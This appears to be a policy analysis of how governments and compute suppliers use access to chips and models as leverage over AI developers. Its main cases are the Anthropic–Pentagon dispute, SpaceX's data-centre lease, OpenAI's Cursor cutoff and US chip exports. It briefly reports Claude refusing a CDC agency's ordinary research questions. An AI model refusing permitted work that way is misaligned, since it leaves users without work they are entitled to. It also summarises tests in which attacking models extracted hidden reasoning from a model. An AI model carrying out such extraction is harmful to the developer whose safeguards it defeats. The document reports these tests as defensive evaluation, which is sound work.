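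The negotiations were polite until 24 February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The Pentagon would also stop other agencies and its own partners from working with Anthropic. Or, rather than shut the company out as a danger to national security, the Pentagon might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

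Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the ultimatum expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth followed with a much wider order that barred all contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military from doing any business with Anthropic, effective immediately, and he called the decision final.

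Taken literally, Hegseth's order covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military and also run or resell Anthropic's models. Anthropic could therefore have lost compute as well as customers, although the Pentagon supplied neither its chips nor its data centres. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order, but an order without legal basis can evidently still frighten customers until a court stops it. By the time of the concession, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, defence contractors were looking at how to drop Claude, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

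The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. It kept Anthropic out of defence contracts, but contractors could still use Claude in their other work. Amodei told customers on 5 March that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected.

The Pentagon justified the label by saying it feared being cut off itself. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's own systems. The government then dropped that argument and claimed instead that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. Judge Lin pointed out that many defence software suppliers could also deliver sabotaged software.

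Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case better than its own memo did. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A commander can reasonably want to know before an operation that the software will work for any lawful use. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but it doesn't explain the attempt to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

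### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the first statute. Semafor noted at the time that the Pentagon could still find other suppliers and did not have to use Anthropic.

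The other designation stayed in force because the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case went on (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but described it as "relatively contained". They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict. They also cited evidence that Anthropic had profited from its refusal. Amodei had told staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had risen to second place in the App Store.

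On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that open disagreement over contract terms does not amount to such a risk. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not be enough, and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them publicly. Her evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

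Relations with the rest of the government were improving by then. In early September Lutnick said in an interview that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic" (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Michael answered a day later that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). The label did still stand under the second statute, though his statement sounded like defiance of Judge Lin.

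The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the judges relied on. Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Lin had found similar evidence weak. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a question about the operation, and Amodei had then confirmed that the company didn't object.

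The courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had no connection with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The D.C. Circuit's finding has broader implications for leverage because, if it stands, the Pentagon may exclude an American company from its supply chain for insisting on limits to how customers use its product. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that developers would then have less reason to adopt such limits, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

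On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour.

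According to the latest reports, Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks Trump's order, the contractor boycott and the first designation, but the second designation remains in force. Defence contractors must remove Claude from their Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The Pentagon has not obtained "all lawful uses" from Anthropic. It has dropped a supplier it no longer wanted, which it could have done in February by ending the contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the military still had a supplier. The Pentagon may also have made other suppliers more compliant, though nobody has shown that it did. The cutoff has also complicated access to Mythos, which officials still want for its cybersecurity abilities. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it in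 April.

### Why one dispute ended in 18 days

Commerce's demand was easier to meet than the Pentagon's. Anthropic had thought the flaw trivial, but it could train a classifier in under three weeks without giving up anything it believed in. The Pentagon wanted it to change its principles by dropping the two limits, which Anthropic told the court would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company may refuse to give up its purpose whatever the penalty. Even if Anthropic had cared only about profit, it might have hesitated, because it markets itself as the careful developer and its customers and staff had noticed the stand it took.

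The loss in June was also larger and more certain. Anthropic's two newest models became unavailable worldwide within hours. Only weeks earlier, the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Few investors would want to buy shares in a company whose best product the government can shut off at short notice. Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

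The Pentagon's threat also looked large, but most of it depended on the contractor boycott. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's maximum annual value. Judge Lin blocked the boycott after 27 days. Anthropic still lost Pentagon contracts and business from contractors' Pentagon work, but it could evidently withstand those losses.

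In June, Anthropic also had a clearer way to end the suspension. Commerce officials said privately what it would take, and within two weeks they began lifting the suspension by restoring Mythos to about 100 organisations. In the other dispute, Hegseth called the decision final while Michael was still emailing draft contract language. A company that receives both messages cannot sensibly estimate whether giving in would help.

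The government made this worse in its later court filings by arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic whatever the contract said, because the company might secretly alter a model in advance. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If so, p and q in the earlier inequality would have been equal, and Anthropic would have had no reason to comply. That probably overstates how things looked at the time, because Hegseth had offered a real choice on 24 February, and lawyers wrote the filing months later to defend a decision already made. Still, saying that it would have punished the company anyway weakens the government's next ultimatum.

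Access to a court also mattered, but suing was a better option in March than in June. In March Anthropic had a strong legal case and got an injunction 17 days after filing. In June its case looked weaker. Rozenshtein, who had called the supply chain label legally dubious, thought the export order was at least plausible on its face, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Even if Anthropic had won an injunction as quickly as in March, it would have come on about the day the suspension ended anyway. Negotiation was at least as fast and didn't put the relationship with the government at risk.

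The two departments also differed in how long they could keep up the pressure. Schelling argued that in compellence, whoever applies the punishment has to be able to tolerate it. The June suspension hurt the National Security Agency and threatened the reputation of an industry the administration wanted to promote, so both sides needed a quick settlement. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. With the contract gone and those suppliers in place, the Pentagon could leave things as they were.

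All of these differences made a settlement more likely in June than in February, so the two cases can't show which of them mattered most. Nobody has paired an easy demand with a modest loss, which might still have succeeded in 18 days. Nobody has used a worldwide shutdown to press the demands on surveillance and weapons either, and that might have made Anthropic give in.

The cases are also not independent of each other. By June, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months and had good reason to avoid a second dispute. Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, so Anthropic could not be sure that the order was only about a classifier. It may have agreed quickly partly because of what happened in February, in which case the suspension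 itself had less influence.

Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalize from. It was already testing its models with the government and publicly supported stronger rules, so Commerce was pushing it further in a direction it had chosen. A developer that thought the safeguards pointless, or that had no listing to protect, might have fought the same order for much longer.

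## What happens when a commercial supplier sets the conditions?

Anthropic also rents compute from a company that competes with it. On 6 May 2026 it announced that it would rent the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The data centre belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February.

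That same month Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). By May, SpaceX and Anthropic had good reasons to deal with each other. Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter it grew at an annualised rate of eighty times, which left it short of compute, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports. SpaceX had chips to spare, because xAI had built Colossus 1 to train Grok and Grok's users never used its full capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

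### Musk's condition

In a reply on X, Musk claimed that SpaceX had the right to take back its chips if Claude ever "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing doesn't show whether its agreements with Anthropic include terms about harm. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage summarizing the agreements, which covers the price, the end date and each side's right to leave on 90 days' notice, but not harm. The summary may leave clauses out, however, and SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that it did not have to file the agreements themselves.

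The terms changed over the summer. The table compares SpaceX's June prospectus with Anthropic's October registration statement, using passages and calculations from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full capacity, expected in December |
| Total | About $44–46 billion, through May 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
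| When either side may first give notice | After three months | January 2027 under one agreement, March 2027 under the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease, which fits a three-month period when neither side could give notice, followed by a 90-day notice period. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The October terms give Anthropic more security, since neither side can leave before about April 2027 under one agreement and the end of May under the other.

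Until then, SpaceX would need something like Musk's clause to take the compute back under the contract. After that, it can leave the contract without giving a reason, and the clause would only let it skip the 90-day wait.

A right to leave for any reason is a poor way to enforce a condition, because the developer can lose its access however well it behaves. Musk said in May that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back at some point." Anthropic can't prevent that by making Claude safer. In the earlier inequality, SpaceX's own need for chips raises q, the chance of losing access despite complying. Musk did promise that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would give it a reasonable way out, but that is an assurance about notice, unrelated to Anthropic's conduct.

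### What a cut-off would cost SpaceX

On 1 June, SpaceX's lawyers told the regulator that if its agreements with Anthropic ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was arguing that it could keep the contracts out of its filings since its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic.

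SpaceX did have other customers. Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models, agreed to pay it $150 million a month from July, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Google's contract sets a fee of $920 million a month from October, as IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reports.

This kind of shortage makes it cheaper for a supplier to carry out a threat. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, SpaceX would lose about $3.1 billion in rent, at the December rate, for each month the chips stood idle. The loss might be close to nothing if a new tenant were waiting, but it would exceed $18 billion if SpaceX needed six months to find one.

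However, leasing the chips to someone else works much better for a permanent cut-off than for a suspension. A new tenant will want a contract, probably for years, so SpaceX would have no chips to give back if Anthropic then met the condition. A shortage therefore makes SpaceX's threat more credible but undermines its promise to restore access. SpaceX could avoid this by using the chips for Grok in the meantime, but it had leased out Colossus 1 partly because Grok didn't need it.

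Anthropic's payments have also grown too large to replace easily. Google and Reflection together pay about a third of what Anthropic will pay from December, so SpaceX would need more than three additional customers of Google's size to replace Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. At the December rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. That would be over 40 per cent of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level and Google's full fee were added.

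In August Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's summary of a New York Times report. On 18 November he said Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted far more capacity. Losing Anthropic as a customer would hurt SpaceX much more than its lawyers suggested in June. It would hurt Anthropic too, although Anthropic has other compute suppliers. Neither company would gain much by testing what Musk's remark means.

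### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI complained that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. xAI had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation.

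OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of a breach, and it did not publicly name any condition that SpaceX could meet to keep the models. Its contract gave it a right to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. This helps explain why it acted before anything had gone wrong, since it might have lost that right if it had waited for SpaceX to misuse the models.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and that the two teams were talking. Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, but Cursor had substitutes. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI unit and launched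 in July, according to Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

While OpenAI is pulling its models from Cursor, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more compute for running Claude there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Anthropic had the same reason as OpenAI to worry about distillation, but it also stood to lose access to a data centre. The market research firm IDC (2026) considers Anthropic's need for SpaceX's compute a plausible reason for its decision. If that is right, SpaceX's position as a supplier influenced Anthropic without anybody making a threat.

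Under the planned cut, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned, which fits awkwardly with a fear that SpaceX would copy them, although OpenAI would have had a direct contract with many of these users.

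On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool would get the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, under stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) gives the details that the companies released. Nobody has published the protections, so outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX conceded.

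OpenAI may have changed its mind because it had found a way to protect itself. In its announcement, OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The company did not say what the progress was, but it had recently strengthened its defences against distillation.

The Korean journalist 송 (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of one such defence in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다*. A model works through intermediate reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI hides this reasoning because a competitor could use it to train a similar model. Six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The defence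 doesn't stop anyone from training on the visible answers, but OpenAI now has to trust SpaceX less than it did in August.

There are also commercial explanations. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed speculation by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its own stock market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data centre customer.

OpenAI may have been enforcing its terms, fighting a competitor, or both. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC judged that leaving Cursor would strengthen Codex. The ban on distillation protects OpenAI commercially by stopping rivals from copying its work, but it also stops dangerous abilities from reaching models with weaker safeguards. Musk's admission gave OpenAI a real reason for distrust, and OpenAI probably would not have given Cursor more models in December if it had mainly wanted to damage the company.

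### Anthropic and Windsurf

Competition played a clearer part in Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, another coding tool. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that it had less than five days' notice. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly gave the expected purchase as a major reason. Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

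Anthropic offered Windsurf no way to regain access by changing its conduct. Windsurf had broken no rule that it could promise to follow in future, and it could remove Anthropic's objection only by not selling itself to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other cloud providers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini model at a discount.

OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and Cognition, another AI company, bought it instead. Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's access to Claude because its owner was no longer going to be a rival. There is no sign, though, that Anthropic had cut Windsurf off to stop the sale to OpenAI.

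Anthropic did invoke its terms that August, when it cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI had violated a ban on using Anthropic's coding tools to build competing products. Such terms are standard among leading developers and give any developer that sells to a rival a ready reason to stop.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Microsoft had no such rivalry with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency. The unit was a cloud customer, not an AI developer, so the case shows how a supplier enforces its terms but is little evidence of how a developer would respond.

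In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit had stored a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no breach of its terms. After the report, it ordered another review, with an outside law firm.

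The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including accounts and internal messages, and did not read the customer's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the ministry because Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

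The cut covered only particular storage and AI subscriptions, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and its other business with the military. Microsoft did not publicly set terms for restoring the unit's services.

By then the unit had reportedly moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. The Guardian's sources said that it did so within days of the August article and planned to put the archive on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which may have been what it most wanted after months of employee protests, but it probably did not stop the surveillance itself. An AI developer could also move its model weights to safety if a public investigation gave it several weeks' warning.

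### What a supplier can observe

A supplier is best placed to enforce a condition when its own records show whether the customer has met it. Microsoft could check its billing records, and OpenAI can look for groups of accounts being used together to copy a model. A change of ownership is public. Even so, outsiders exposed two of these problems before the supplier acted. Journalists found the phone archive, and Musk admitted the distillation under cross-examination in a lawsuit.

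Like other compute providers, SpaceX normally can't see inside its customers' jobs, so it has no record that would show whether Claude had harmed humanity. It would probably learn of any harm from the news, and would then have to decide whether it counted as harm to humanity.

A developer can't reliably comply with a condition whose meaning depends on a rival's opinion. If criminals used Claude to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, Anthropic could call this misuse that its safeguards had failed to catch, while Musk could call it harm to humanity. He has already called Claude evil because he thought it was biased, and he runs a competitor that could use the chips.

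Because nobody can list every danger in advance, a supplier might want a vague condition that lets it act at once in an emergency that everyone recognises. For ordinary enforcement, though, a supplier would do better with a narrower condition, such as a requirement that an outside evaluator test each new model before release and send the supplier the result. The supplier could then check for the evaluator's report instead of judging the model.

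Such a condition would be only as effective as the test, and the supplier would have to be willing to lose a customer to enforce it, which for SpaceX would mean risking $3.1 billion a month.

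## What has withholding chips obtained from other countries and their developers?

When a government withholds chips, the chipmakers bear the lost sales, whereas SpaceX would itself lose a tenant by cutting off Anthropic. The United States has withheld AI chips from foreign companies since 2022, with mixed results. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips. China's chip designers lost access to American design software in 2025 and regained it within six weeks because their government made concessions over rare earths. When the United States reopened sales of Nvidia chips to China in 2025 and again in 2026, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them.

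### G42 and the United Arab Emirates

G42 builds data centres and AI models with backing from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It used to buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms gear and AI chips, and hold shares in Chinese technology companies. From 2023 the US required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the UAE, and American officials pressed G42 to cut its ties with China.

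In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its Chinese shareholdings. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security terms that the US and UAE governments supported. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud division, Core42, said that G42 had designed a "regulated technology environment" under an assurance agreement between the two governments. This environment guards the chips against physical diversion and controls who can log in to them. He said that the US government and Microsoft both had a large say in the design.

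The chips came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In February 2026 G42 said it intended to add cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the system could let American policymakers see whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. The UAE's ambassador announced the arrival of the first Nvidia shipments in May 2026, almost two and a half years after Xiao's statement. On 10 July, BIS moved the UAE into the group of America's closest export partners and allowed G42 and Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence.

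This is the clearest case of a foreign developer changing its conduct for access. G42 could meet the main demand itself by replacing suppliers and selling shares, and it wanted American chips badly enough to do so. G42's security measures may have made the approvals possible, but money and diplomacy probably determined their timing. G42 had broken with Huawei well before President Trump visited the UAE in May 2025, when the two countries announced a vast AI campus. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US.

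BIS gives several reasons for its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). It credits the UAE with effective export controls, and also cites Emirati help during the American military operation against Iran and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the US. G42 can't tell from this explanation how much its security work counted.

Under a new condition in the rule, G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", or they must apply to keep their approval. Without further notice from BIS, the approval expires on that date, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

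Nobody outside the department seems to know what the condition means. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that specialists in export controls had never seen such language. Registering the company in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. The condition may be a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, leverage in the wider relationship, or a step towards an American government stake.

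A full change of ownership could hurt G42's business considerably. It sells "sovereign AI", computing power that other governments can rent while keeping legal control of their data. American police with a warrant can obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world, so G42 might have to give up this selling point to keep the chips. It has said only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all applicable requirements.

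The clause is the kind of further demand that Cebul and colleagues argue makes a strong state's promises hard to believe. G42 replaced its Chinese equipment and accepted American oversight, but it may now lose licence-free access because of its nationality, which no security measure can change. BIS may well renew the approval, but a company in another country considering the same bargain would have reason to worry that Washington will demand more later.

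### Chip-design software and rare earths

Engineers design chips with specialised software, most of which comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a US-based division of Germany's Siemens. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told all three that they needed licences to sell to China, and they cut off Chinese customers. The department withdrew the requirement at the start of July, and the companies restored access.

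Chinese chip designers had not caused the suspension and could not end it, because Washington's complaint was against Beijing. In April, China had begun to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Manufacturers need these metals for electric motors and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. American officials accused China of holding back shipments after a truce in May. In June, negotiators in London agreed that China would approve rare-earth exports and the US would drop the measures it had taken in response, including the software restriction.

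The concession the US obtained was only a partial return to the trade it had until April. The US had withheld jet engine parts and ethane as well as the software, so nobody can say how much the software contributed. In November 2026 Chinese exports of rare earths to the US were still about 75 per cent below their level before the controls, according to an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. They were that low despite a broader trade deal in October 2025, which the two presidents extended in September 2026.

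China could bargain this way because it controlled a chokepoint of its own. The UAE also has some influence in Washington, through its investments and the American bases on its soil, but it has nothing it could withhold that would disrupt American factories within weeks.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within US performance limits. In April 2025, the US required a licence for it anyway, which halted sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration reversed itself three months later. The administration asked nothing of the Chinese developers that would use the chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick connected the reversal with the agreement over rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to share its H20 revenue with the US government.

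According to an article on SoylentNews, Beijing then banned its largest technology companies from buying hardware that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, claiming that Chinese chips were now as capable.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that the US would allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would deny a licence for such a chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, allows case-by-case review if the exporter meets certain conditions.

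| Condition | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Exports must not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need | Protect American supply |
| Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50 per cent of those to American users | Limit China's computing power |
| The buyer must screen its customers, protect the site and block unauthorised remote users | Keep the chips from barred users |
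| The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries | Keep the chips from barred users |
| An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment | Confirm the chip's performance |

Buyers have to meet these conditions to qualify, but none of them concerns how safely a Chinese developer tests or releases its models, so a developer could meet them all and still train a dangerous model on its H200s. BIS was trying to keep the chips from the Chinese military and to protect American supply.

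Chinese companies also needed their own government's approval. Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware, under a ratio of 70 to 30, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In March, Nvidia was restarting H200 production after reports of full Chinese approval (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026)). Two months later, it had not delivered any H200s. The US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*).

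Beijing reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the US on the way to China so that Washington could collect its 25 per cent. If so, a term the US added to raise money gave China a reason to refuse the whole offer.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received about 10,000 H200s, which they could use only in Hong Kong (BGR, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026)). The United States had allowed each company to receive up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

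On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the previous quarter, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to import them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

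The US had been much more willing to sell chips than China was to buy them. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. Some were for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. These figures come from a congressional report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the US needed no further limits on sales of older chips, since it had moved that week to block Chinese companies' remote access to the newest ones. In early December the January rule still allowed H200 sales, but China was restricting imports and Nvidia had no shipments planned.

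Early in 2026 the US Commerce Department showed its draft conditions to Nvidia, which passed them to two of the buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for comment and then explained their position to US agencies. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that nobody has established whether the department adopted their edits, and that the department called such consultation longstanding practice. It is sensible to ask developers which conditions they can meet, because an impossible condition gets no compliance. But Kessler was also pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A buyer that sees the regulator is eager to approve a sale has little reason to fear a refusal. In October a Chinese university reportedly bought H200s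 despite being on the US export blacklist.

### The dispute over bargaining with controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips abroad keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, while bans push China to build its own. He has a large financial interest in this argument and has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). In remarks to Congress on 1 December, he warned that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market from which it can expand abroad (IBTimes UK, *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*). Kessler similarly defended the H200 rule, saying controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

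If Huang is right, selling now also creates leverage for later, because a developer that has built everything around Nvidia's chips loses more when sales stop. But Beijing understands this too, and has rationed imports. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded in February that the H200 policy was helping Chinese developers with a short-term shortage of compute without altering China's drive for self-sufficiency. It also warned that stricter monitoring gives China another reason to stop relying on American chips, which shortens the period in which the US has any leverage. Huang could reply that the earlier bans made Beijing cautious, and they may have, but selling the H200 in 2026 hasn't changed that.

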